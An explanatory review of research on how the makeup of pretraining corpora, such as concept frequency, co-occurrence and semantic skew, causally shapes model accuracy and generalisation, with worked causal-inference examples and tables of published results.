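# How the composition of pretraining data changes what models output, and how far it limits generalisation to new domains

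## What it means for training data to cause an output

A large language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of its development. The developer gathers a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's parameters start as random numbers. Given a passage from the corpus, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this process on successive batches of text, and a run can cover trillions of tokens. Models that recognise or generate images have a comparable first stage, with a corpus of pictures and captions. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it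 further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

The facts, grammar and prejudices that a trained model reproduces come from its training corpus. Researchers study how this happens by changing the corpus, or by comparing what different parts of it contain, and measuring the model's behaviour. A web corpus covers some things millions of times and others hardly at all. Much of this research concerns how far that unevenness stops a model from working on inputs unlike its training data, which is unclear.

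### How corpora differ

The easiest property to count is concept frequency, the number of training examples in which a concept appears. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 4,029 concepts from standard image tests, such as "goldfish", "abbey" and "brushing teeth", and counted the training pairs in which both the picture and its caption matched each concept.

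Co-occurrence is the appearance of two terms in the same sentence or document. The number of documents that name both Dante and Florence is an easily counted proxy for the number that give Dante's birthplace, but an imperfect one, because a document can name both without saying where he was born. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, sampled 300 quiz questions and, for each, read one document that named both the subject and the answer. A third of the documents held enough information to answer the question, another 27% held something relevant, and the rest were no use.

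Corpora also differ in the share that each source contributes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained on about 6 trillion tokens, with 76.1% from general web pages and 2.56% from mathematical web pages. The developers chose these shares. They used 4.51 trillion of the 8.14 trillion tokens they had from general web pages, but repeated the mathematical pages, so 34.1 billion tokens became 152 billion and the average page was used more than four times. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a more recent corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens with a similar make-up. Web documents have the largest share, followed by science, code, mathematics, and synthetic questions and answers.

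The last property of a corpus is which combinations of concepts it covers. A corpus can contain many pictures of cats, mice and chasing, but none of a mouse chasing a cat.

### The counterfactual model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model can complete "The capital city of France is" because it was trained on documents naming both Paris and France. The causal effect of those documents is the difference between this model and the counterfactual model, the one that training would have produced if the documents had been removed from the corpus and everything else had stayed the same. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), who retrain models on edited documents in *Rewriting History*, point out that any measurable change counts as an effect under this definition, even if the documents are not the sole cause of the answer and accuracy does not drop to zero without them.

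A given model either trained on a text or did not, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a term from statistics. A laboratory with enough money can train the model again without the text, which is impossible with a patient who has already taken a drug, but the two models may also differ by chance. The parameters start at random values and the documents arrive in a random order, both set by a number called the random seed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, which the corpus helps to shape.

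The usual way to handle chance is to compare averages. The average treatment effect, in the notation of the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), with X for the treatment, is

E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)]

Y is the outcome, such as a quiz score. X is 1 if the model trained on the changed corpus and 0 if it trained on the original. The operator do( ) means that the researcher sets X to that value rather than observing it. The bar means "given", and E is the expected value, the average over everything left to vary. What is left to vary differs between studies, so average treatment effects reported in two papers can measure different things. A study may average over training runs, or over texts or test questions for a single model. Lesci and colleagues, for example, average over all the texts in one training batch.

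In a hypothetical experiment, a team trains three models on the original corpus, and they score 60, 62 and 61 on a quiz, an average of 61. Three models trained on an edited corpus score 55, 57 and 53, an average of 55, so the estimated effect of the edit is 55 − 61 = −6 points. If the team had trained only one model on each corpus, it might have got scores of 60 and 57 and reported a loss of 3 points, or 62 and 53 and reported a loss of 9. It would also have had no way to tell how far off its estimate was. The models that scored 57 and 53 were trained on identical data, so a 4-point gap between single runs could be due to chance alone. Even with three runs on each corpus, the estimate of −6 has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which makes it decent evidence of a loss and a rough guide to its size.

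How much random variation between training runs matters depends on the outcome being measured. Pretraining is expensive, and many papers report only one run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) supports this practice with a check in which three continuations of one model, each trained on different data for the last tenth of training, averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten benchmarks. But the three shared the first nine tenths of their training, so the check leaves out most of the random variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty complete runs of small models and also found mostly consistent behaviour, with some outliers. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters, even with the order of the data fixed.

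The average effect of training data can also be stable across training runs when its effects on individual tests are not. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measures how much a model gains from initial training on an artificial bracket language before it is trained on ordinary text. Across three seeds, the gain in the average benchmark score was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have given the wrong sign.

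Performance seems to vary most between random seeds when the inputs are unfamiliar. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, word error rate varied across six seeds by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data and by 8.57 points on recordings from elsewhere. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models, differing only in seed, on artificial statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. All the models ended within 5% of one another in pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them on a new geometric task, using cities from the Americas or cities from the rest of the world but never both together, and tested them on mixed sets. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30.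 Anyone who compared a lucky run on one corpus with an ordinary run on another would have mistaken the effect of the seed for an effect of the corpus. These were tiny models trained on artificial data, and the spread may well be smaller in large models, but the risk applies to performance on unfamiliar inputs, which is what matters for transfer.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that removing a training example can leave the mean result almost unchanged but sharply widen the spread between runs. The average treatment effect would then be close to zero, even though the example affected the results.

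Some researchers instead ask how one particular model would have behaved if trained on other data, which *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes from how a newly initialised model would have behaved. This question has an exact answer if every source of randomness is controlled, but that is hard to do. Nadkarni and colleagues found that repeating the same stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same documents in the same order, gave different results. They attribute this to noise from spreading the work over many processors, so they repeat their runs.

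Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, showed at small scale that the size of a data effect depends on when it is measured. They trained 32 models of 124 million parameters, in sets whose members were identical to the last bit until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch. Fifty steps later, in all eight seeds, models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than models that had seen a different one in its place, by about 0.04 nats, or roughly 4% more probability per token. By the end of training the difference was no longer detectable, although for one of the two passages the test could have missed an effect larger than the original one.

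### Why correlation is not enough

Retraining is expensive, so the natural first step is to check whether a finished model does better on things its corpus mentions more often. It usually does. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from models trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Edmonton and Alberta appear together in 7,147 sentences of that corpus, and the model correctly completes "Edmonton is the capital city of" with "Alberta". Jayapura and Papua appear together in only 112, and the model completes the equivalent sentence with "Indonesia" instead of "Papua".

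The other seven thousand sentences may not explain the difference, because Edmonton and Jayapura differ in many ways besides their counts. A confounder is a factor that affects both the data property under study and the model's output, and so distorts the apparent relation between them. Frequent concepts tend to be easier and better documented, with clear statements of the basic facts in reliable places. Training data about them also tends to resemble the test more closely, since the people who write tests draw on the same web as the people who build corpora. Udandarao and colleagues note that this resemblance might explain their own results, because as a concept becomes more frequent, the corpus probably also contains more images that look like the test images.

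Counting estimates E[Y | X=1] − E[Y | X=0], which contains no do( ) operator. This difference equals the average treatment effect only if the two groups don't differ in any other way that matters. Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured by comparing only cases that match on them (backdoor adjustment), but confounders that nobody has thought of still bias the result.

Kandpal and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that questions about rare facts are harder, by looking at how well people answered them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models. This counts against the idea that the rare questions are badly worded or confusing. It is weaker evidence on whether the facts are harder to retain, because the human annotators had the relevant passage in front of them and the models had to answer from memory. Kandpal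 and colleagues accepted that unknown confounders might remain, and went on to retrain a model.

### Removal and replacement

Retraining deals with the differences between Edmonton and Jayapura, since both models can be asked the same question. But nobody can change only one thing about a corpus, and removing documents also makes it smaller. Kandpal and colleagues deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of quiz questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained the counterfactual model for 30% fewer steps, which alone made it slightly worse. They allowed for this by looking only at the questions whose documents had been deleted. This helps, but a model with less training would presumably do somewhat worse on those questions too.

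Nadkarni and colleagues mostly replace the documents they suspect of causing an output with unrelated ones, which keeps the dataset size and the length of training the same. However, the new text may have its own effects, and a large replacement shifts word frequencies and the mix of topics. Changing a few words in each document introduces fewer other differences, but the effect may be too small to detect.

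Adding text raises the same problem from the other side. In Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), *Train Once, Answer All*, the experimental texts take the place of ordinary ones, 1.8% of the corpus in all. At that scale the loss of the ordinary text hardly matters. With larger additions it does, as the two designs in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) make plain:

| Design | What stays fixed | What else changes as code increases |
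|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Total data, at 132 billion tokens | Natural language shrinks, to 13.2 billion tokens when code is 90% |
| Additive | Natural language, at 132 billion tokens | The total grows, to 264 billion tokens when code is 50% |

In the competitive design, a model may get worse because of the added code or because of the missing language data. In the additive design, an improvement may come from the code or from the extra training. The claim that code helps is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the code is being compared with.

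Ordinary data cleaning has the same problem. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) notes that filters for toxic language may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect, and that removing duplicates changes how often particular facts appear. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the intended cleaning and these side effects.

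### Three senses of "new"

Whether a model generalises depends on what counts as new. A test item can be a new example of something familiar, such as a goldfish photograph that was not in the corpus, for a model trained on thousands of other goldfish. It can be a new combination of known elements, such as a mouse chasing a cat, for a model that has seen only cats chasing mice. Success on such combinations is called compositional generalisation. A test item can also come from a new domain. A domain is a group of examples that share a source or style, so pencil sketches are a new domain for a model trained only on photographs. Out-of-distribution generalisation is good performance on kinds of input that the training data did not contain.

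Researchers do not always use labels that reflect these differences. They have long called an image model's performance "zero-shot" when the model was not trained specifically for the test. Udandarao and colleagues argue that the term should mean success on concepts absent from training, and that the test concepts are common in the training corpora. A good score may then show only that the model can handle new examples of familiar concepts. Yang and Park call their mixed sets of cities out-of-distribution, but every city in them had appeared in pretraining, so in the terms used here only the combination is new.

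The senses are easier to keep apart in an artificial setting. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of letters and simple rules. One rule moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCY into CCYN. A test is compositional if it chains rules from training in a new way, partly out of distribution if only some of its rules appeared in training, and fully out of distribution if none did. In a web corpus of trillions of tokens, showing that a combination or a style never appeared would take a separate research project.

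### Semantic skew

Semantic skew is uneven coverage of concepts, domains or their combinations in a corpus. Web data are heavily skewed. In every corpus that Udandarao and colleagues examined, a large fraction of the concepts were rare. Collecting more web data may not help much, because different crawls are skewed in similar ways. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five text corpora, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

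The image generator DALL·E 3 repeatedly got pictures wrong when the objects and the relation between them were each common but their combination was not. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suspect that this happens because the quantity of training data has grown much faster than the range of distinct situations in it. They measure the gap by completeness and balance, roughly whether every concept appears in every role and how evenly.

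The claim that skew limits transfer is causal, and the average treatment effect makes it precise. Let X=1 be a corpus with more even coverage, X=0 a skewed corpus of the same size, and Y accuracy on combinations or domains that neither corpus contains. If skew limits transfer, the effect is positive. Evening out a corpus means adding rare combinations, which can easily include some from the test by accident. Accuracy would then rise simply because the test is no longer new.

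"Limits" could mean two things here. Skewed training data might only slow generalisation, so that a model needs much more data or longer training before it can handle unfamiliar combinations. Or it might cap the model's accuracy on those combinations, however much equally skewed data is added. Accuracy in a short experiment would be low in both cases, so distinguishing them requires training long enough to see whether accuracy is still rising.

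## How accuracy rises with the number of times a concept appears

If uneven coverage limits what models can do, they should do worst on the concepts that appear least in their training data. Researchers have tested this in arithmetic, trivia, translation and image recognition, and accuracy almost always rises with concept frequency. It is much harder to show that the higher frequency causes the higher accuracy.

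### Numbers and quiz questions

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) made an early plot of this kind for arithmetic. Someone who can multiply should manage 23 × 18 about as well as 24 × 18, however often each number appears in print. The researchers tested three models of up to 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. The models were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text that EleutherAI had also published. The researchers counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, then asked the models to multiply common numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50.

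With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model got 36% of the multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth. It got 88% of the addition problems right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the rare numbers in this test appeared millions of times in the pretraining corpus.

Converting decades to years was an exception. When the model was given eight examples, it got 99.6% right and the gap disappeared. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the conversion only requires adding a zero, so a model that has learned the rule doesn't need to have seen the particular number often. They acknowledge, however, that they may have counted the wrong thing for this task. They also say they make no causal claim. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which is an obvious confounder,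 because 10 × 18 is easier than 87 × 18 whatever the corpus contains.

Kandpal and colleagues found a similar rise in accuracy for facts. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its corpus, and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. A relevant document names both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. Counts of documents that name only the subject or only the answer also correlated with accuracy overall, but they didn't predict it among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times. This makes it less likely that the subject's fame explains the rise, because a famous subject seems to help little when few documents link it to the answer.

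Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. This estimate extrapolates several orders of magnitude from one family of models released in 2022, and it is weak evidence about models with better data or training methods.

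The strongest part of the study is an experiment that compared a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained on the full corpus with one of the same size trained after about 30% of the corpus was removed. The removed documents were those relevant to 100 questions from each tenfold range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It fell little on questions that had few, because the model trained on the full corpus had also got most of those wrong.

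The retrained model's shorter training could produce a weaker version of the same pattern, but it made the model only slightly worse overall, so the missing documents probably account for most of the drop in accuracy. The experiment is evidence that having at least some relevant documents causes higher accuracy. It does not show how accuracy changes between the extremes, such as when 1,000 relevant documents are cut to 100.

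### Images and captions

Udandarao and colleagues made the most extensive count, covering 4,029 concepts from 27 tests: 17 of classifying images, 2 of matching images with captions and 8 of generating images from a description. They compared 34 models and five corpora, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image–caption pairs. Of the models, 24 generate images and the other ten are versions of CLIP, which learns to tell which caption belongs to which image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the name of every possible class and picks the closest match.

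To count the captions that mention a concept, the team reduced every noun to its dictionary form and built an index from words to captions. For a concept of several words, they looked up each word and kept the captions that contained all of them. To find concepts in the images, they ran a tagging model called RAM++ over every image, with a short description of each concept to look for. They then kept only the pairs in which both the caption and the image matched, because captions often describe the image poorly. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the corpus, the caption and image had no listed concept in common.

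Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts by their counts, averaged the accuracy in each group, and found that the averages lay close to a straight line when they put the count on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy = a + b · log10(frequency)

Here a is the accuracy for a concept with a single example, and b is the number of points gained each time the count grows tenfold. If b is 10, going from 100 examples to 1,000 raises the logarithm from 2 to 3, so accuracy rises by 10 points. Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 also raises accuracy by 10 points, but it takes 900,000 more examples rather than 900. This is the "exponential" need for data described in the paper. The line has to flatten eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

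The measured slopes are in the same range as the one in the invented example. The table shows average classification accuracy (%) for three of the CLIP models, by the number of matching pairs in the corpus.

| Corpus and model size | None | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs), 102 million parameters | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| YFCC-15M (15 million pairs), 150 million parameters | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
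| LAION-400M (400 million pairs), 428 million parameters | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Between the 1–10 column and the last, accuracy rises by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in matches in the smallest corpus, and by about 6 in the largest. But the differences between rows are bigger than most of the differences within them. Accuracy on concepts with 1 to 10 matches is 14% in the first row and 59% in the third. When the model is larger and has seen far more of everything else, the number of examples of a concept evidently matters less than one might expect from the formula.

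The "None" column appears to contradict the claim that these models cannot handle concepts absent from training. With the largest corpus, accuracy was 60% on concepts without a single matching pair, slightly higher than on those with 1 to 10. Perhaps the model recognises an unfamiliar concept from its name and from related things in its training data, or perhaps the concept was in the corpus but wasn't counted. A concept with a count of zero in 400 million pairs may well have dozens of real examples there, because Udandarao and colleagues set their tagger to avoid false matches even if that meant missing real ones. They left zero counts out of their main plots for this reason.

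In two of the smaller corpora, accuracy dips for concepts with more than 10,000 matches. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that many of these are ambiguous words, such as "watch" and "bear", or broad ones, such as "dog", whose test images vary widely. Accuracy also varies more between individual concepts at high counts. The line describes the average accuracy of a group of concepts and predicts the accuracy of any one concept much less well.

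To test models directly on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built a set of 130,000 photographs called "Let It Wag!". It covers 290 of the least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, half of which have fewer than 100 matches in LAION-400M. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, the standard test of 1,000 classes. The accuracy of the 428-million-parameter model in the table fell from 73% on ImageNet to 47% on the new test. The best model on the new test, which was trained on a different and more heavily filtered corpus, fell only from 83% to 72%.

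Rarity explains only part of the drop. Many of the 290 concepts are bird species or aircraft variants, which are easy to confuse even after many examples. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved. Models therefore seem to learn rare concepts slowly rather than reach a fixed limit, at least up to the best models in the comparison.

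### Combinations of objects

No corpus can cover every combination of even common objects. If accuracy on a pair of objects depended on how often that pair appeared, the data needed would grow with the number of possible pairs, which is far larger than the number of objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP needs to see the combinations at all.

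A later study applied the counting method of Udandarao and colleagues to two standard sets of captioned photographs. For each training corpus, it picked out the test items whose objects had all appeared in training, but never all together in one training pair. When the task was to find the right photograph for a caption, 17% to 44% of items qualified. CLIP put the right photograph in its top ten about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. When the task was to find the right caption for a photograph, it did slightly worse on the new combinations.

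Wiedemer and colleagues could also predict success on a new combination from the counts of its separate objects. They used the geometric mean, which for n objects is the nth root of the product of their counts:

f_avg = (f1 · f2 · … · fn)^(1/n)

If one object appears 100 times and another 1,000,000 times, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so using this mean extends the log-linear trend in accuracy from single objects to groups. Ten times as many examples of either object would raise the mean by a factor of about 3.2, but that takes 900 more examples of the rare object and 9 million more of the common one. If the relation is causal, collecting more of whatever is rare therefore improves accuracy on combinations with the fewest added examples.

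This is good evidence of compositional generalisation, but of an undemanding kind. A caption with three objects counts as new even if every pair of them has already appeared together. A model can also often find the right photograph by checking that each object is present, without working out how the objects relate. The test therefore does not show that CLIP could tell a mouse chasing a cat from a cat chasing a mouse.

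Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations do matter somewhat. They measured how strongly two words go together in captions by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the frequencies of the two words, and p(x, y) is the frequency of their appearing together. The score is zero if they appear together as often as expected by chance, and negative if they do so less often. Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps a pair from scoring low just because one of its words is rare.

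Qu and Xie used an image generator to draw 200,000 pairs of objects and asked CLIP to name one object in each pair. Its accuracy was 14 points higher on the 5% of images with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than on the 5% with the lowest. PMI measures how much more often two concepts appear together than chance would predict. The generator may draw unusual pairs badly, so they also pasted small pictures of a second object onto real photographs. On those images the gap was 10 points. Moving from the smallest to the largest of four CLIP models narrowed the gap on the generated images only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

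The two papers are compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues count a search as successful if the right photograph is anywhere in the top ten, so some loss of accuracy could go undetected. Qu and Xie require a single label when a distracting object is present. Together, the results suggest that CLIP can recognise objects alongside others it has never seen them with, but does so less reliably when the combination is unusual.

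### Facts, skills and representations

Counts seem to explain less when a task requires more than recalling a fact. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) compared trivia, translation, exam questions and mathematical word problems. They mainly used the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were also trained on the Pile. For each task, they collected pairs of related phrases, one from the question and one from the answer, such as a phrase and its translation. They counted the pretraining documents that contained both phrases in a pair.

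For models above a certain size, performance generally rose with these counts on all four tasks. Wang and colleagues also used the counts to make a rough estimate of each answer phrase's probability, dividing the number of documents containing both phrases by the number containing the question phrase. If a model is reproducing its corpus, its own probabilities should rank the answer phrases in a similar order. The rank correlation exceeded 0.35 for trivia and grew with model size, but it was not statistically significant for translation or the word problems. Larger models also produced more translation pairs that appeared in no document.

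Wang and colleagues take this to mean that more relevant text improves translation without the model copying phrase pairs in proportion to their counts. They suggest that the models transfer translation skill from one language to another. Some of the evidence is weak. The translation plot has only six points, one for each language from Hungarian to French, and languages differ in much more than their counts. The Pythia models solved under 5% of the word problems, so there was little skill to explain. A correlation may also exist even if it isn't statistically significant.

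Frequency is also linked to how models represent facts internally. A language model represents "Miles Davis" as a list of numbers. For some relations, such as the one between musicians and the instruments they play, a single linear formula (multiply by a fixed matrix, then add a fixed vector) turns nearly any musician's representation into that of their instrument. Other relations have no such formula. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared together, for about two dozen relations such as a country and its largest city.

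A good linear formula appeared consistently once the average count for a relation passed a threshold. The threshold was about 1,000 for a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 for one with 6 billion, and 4,000 for one with 1 billion. In the two models with saved checkpoints, common relations passed the threshold and had good formulas early in training. Training time alone is therefore less likely to explain the formulas, since it was the same for the rare relations. But common relations may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency.

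Merullo and colleagues measure the quality of a formula with a score misleadingly named "causality". It measures how often they can change the model's output as intended by editing its representation of a subject, for example so that it outputs "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. These edits test causes inside a trained model. The researchers didn't change the training data, so the correlation of 0.82 between the score and the counts doesn't show that higher counts cause higher scores. A model can also know the facts of a relation well when the relation falls far below the threshold. The 7-billion-parameter model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average.

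### Does frequency determine accuracy?

Udandarao and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that concept frequency "determines" performance. Their plots compare different concepts in one corpus, such as goldfish and wormsnakes. But "determines" implies that changing a single concept's frequency would change accuracy on it, for instance that accuracy on wormsnakes would rise by b points if the corpus contained ten times as many of them and was otherwise the same.

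They did test one rival explanation, that frequent concepts simply have more training images resembling the test images. From a corpus of 200 million pairs, they removed the 50 million with the most similar images and trained a new CLIP model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of frequency. Similar training images therefore raise accuracy overall, but they cannot fully explain why it rises with frequency. However, they measured similarity against ImageNet's validation images, so close matches for the other tests, which include satellite pictures and aircraft, may have stayed in the corpus.

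A second control used 30 million artificial images with artificial captions, in which concept frequencies follow a different pattern from the web's. The trend appeared there too, so it is not peculiar to web pages. This control would also rule out the difficulty of concepts as the explanation if the concepts that are rare on the web were common in the artificial data. If the distribution were only flatter, the hard concepts would still be the rarest, and their difficulty could still explain the trend.

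A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to holding difficulty fixed. Udandarao and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for headshots of 360 public figures, and six volunteers judged the results against real photographs. The likeness improved with the logarithm of the number of captions containing the person's name. Difficulty probably doesn't explain this trend, since one face is presumably about as hard to draw as another. But the more famous people may also have clearer photographs and more accurate captions, which would help a model even if the number of pictures were the same.

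The controls leave this kind of confounder open, because none of them changes the frequency of a concept while keeping its examples equally good. Two studies from 2026 change the training data on purpose. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, looked at whole vocabularies. They measured the mismatch between a corpus and a test by

−Σ Q(w) · log2 P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are the word w, P(w) is the share of the corpus's words that are w, and the sum runs over every word in the test. The result, in bits, is low if the words that the test uses most are also common in the corpus. Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters on four web corpora, using the same recipe each time. On all ten tests, the corpora with the better match gave higher accuracy.

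Those corpora also differ in quality and style, so the team next varied the match within a single corpus. They kept the 20% of documents that most improved the match with seven chosen tests and trained new 1.3-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from them. Over three random seeds, average accuracy on those tests was about 4 points higher for one corpus and 3 points higher for another than with the same number of tokens from randomly chosen documents. Accuracy on four other tests hardly changed. Most of the gain remained after the team removed documents that overlapped with the test questions.

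Data composition caused this effect, but word counts may not have, because documents that use the same words as a test probably also resemble it in topic and style. Kim and colleagues used the tests themselves to choose the documents, so they treat the gain as an upper bound. Their measure also did not rank corpora correctly on grammar, arithmetic or tests in other languages.

*Nothing from Something* (2026) describes a much narrower experiment, which directly varies how many training examples contain one concept, the number zero. Models trained without any such examples struggled with problems involving zero. The researchers then included between 1 and 1,024 examples, keeping the other settings the same, and accuracy rose rapidly with the count. This clearly shows that more examples of a concept can raise accuracy, although only in small models on one simple kind of problem. A model that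 had already trained on ordinary language needed fewer examples than one starting from random parameters. How much an extra example helps therefore depends on what else the model has learned, so the rate at which accuracy rises with the count in one corpus may not hold in another.

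## Estimating causal effects from finished models without retraining

Frequency curves cannot rule out confounding, and retraining is expensive, so researchers have also tried to estimate causal effects from existing models. Some adjust for the confounders they can measure. Others look for cases where ordinary training treats texts differently more or less at random.

### Adjusting for a confounder

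In 2022, Elazar and colleagues used adjustment to study how language models complete factual sentences. They first drew a causal graph, a diagram of assumptions in which an arrow from one variable to another means there is a direct effect and a missing arrow means there is none. In their graph, facts about the world affect how often two names share a sentence, those sentences go into the corpus, the corpus shapes the model, and the model and the prompt together determine the output. They revised the graph until they agreed on it.

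One of their questions was whether a model tends to output whichever object appears most often with the subject, such as Alberta for Edmonton. The treatment X is being the subject's most frequent object, and the outcome Y is whether the model outputs that object. The number of sentences that the two names share is a confounder. It affects which object comes first, and it may also affect the output in its own right. The backdoor formula removes its influence, provided that the graph is correct:

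P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

Here z is a value of the confounder, such as "rare" or "frequent", and the sum runs over all its values. The formula averages the outcome rates of the groups defined by z, weighting each group by its share of all cases. A raw comparison weights the groups by their share of treated cases for the treated average and by their share of untreated cases for the untreated average, so it compares two different mixtures of groups.

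Here is an invented example with 2,000 cases. A match means that the model outputs the object in question.

| Shared sentences | Treated cases | Untreated cases | Matches, treated | Matches, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare pairs (80% of all cases) | 250 | 1,350 | 20% | 10% |
| Frequent pairs (20%) | 250 | 150 | 60% | 40% |
| All | 500 | 1,500 | 40% | 13% |

The raw gap is 40 − 13 = 27 points. Much of it arises because frequent pairs make up half of the treated cases but only a tenth of the untreated ones, and frequent pairs produce more matches with or without the treatment. If both groups are given the same weights, 0.8 for less frequent pairs and 0.2 for frequent ones, the treated rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28% and the untreated rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16%. The adjusted effect is 12 points, less than half the raw gap.

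### Matching and anti-patterns

Matching pairs each treated case with the most similar untreated case and drops the rest. In the invented table, it would pair every treated case with an untreated case from the same row, giving an effect of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points. This is higher than 12 because it averages the effect over the treated cases, half of which are frequent pairs, where the treatment has a larger effect. Elazar and colleagues matched first and then applied the formula to the matched cases, so their estimates describe those cases and may not hold for factual questions in general.

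They took their facts from a database based on Wikipedia and tested for three shortcuts:

- **Exact match.** The model repeats a sentence it has memorised. The researchers compared different wordings of the same fact, such as "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta", which is in the corpus, and "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton", which is not.
- **Pattern with object.** The model outputs the object that most often accompanies a phrase, whatever the subject. The comparison is between the phrase's most frequent object and the next most frequent, with the same subject.
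- **Subject with object.** The model outputs the object that most often accompanies the subject, whatever the relation. Apple shares 269 sentences with the browser Safari, for example, and Google shares 256.

Ordinary prompts are a poor test of the last shortcut, because a model that completes "Safari is a product of" with "Apple" may have learned the fact or only an association between "Safari" and "Apple". The researchers wrote 194 anti-patterns, which are prompts that keep the type of answer but change the relation, such as "Safari was sold to". A model that ignores the relation will output "Apple" again. In the paper's examples, the model completes this prompt with "Boeing", but it still completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

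### Effects in 32 small models

All 32 models were masked language models, which learn to fill in a missing word using the text on both sides. Each had fewer than 400 million parameters, so these 2022 results may not carry over to the much larger models that now generate text. The table lists the estimated effects in percentage points. The MultiBERTs are 25 versions of BERT-base that differ only in random seed, and their row shows the mean and standard deviation.

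| Model | Exact match | Pattern with object | Subject with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| MultiBERTs | 3.73 ± 1.18 | 9.12 ± 1.16 | 17.83 ± 0.58 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

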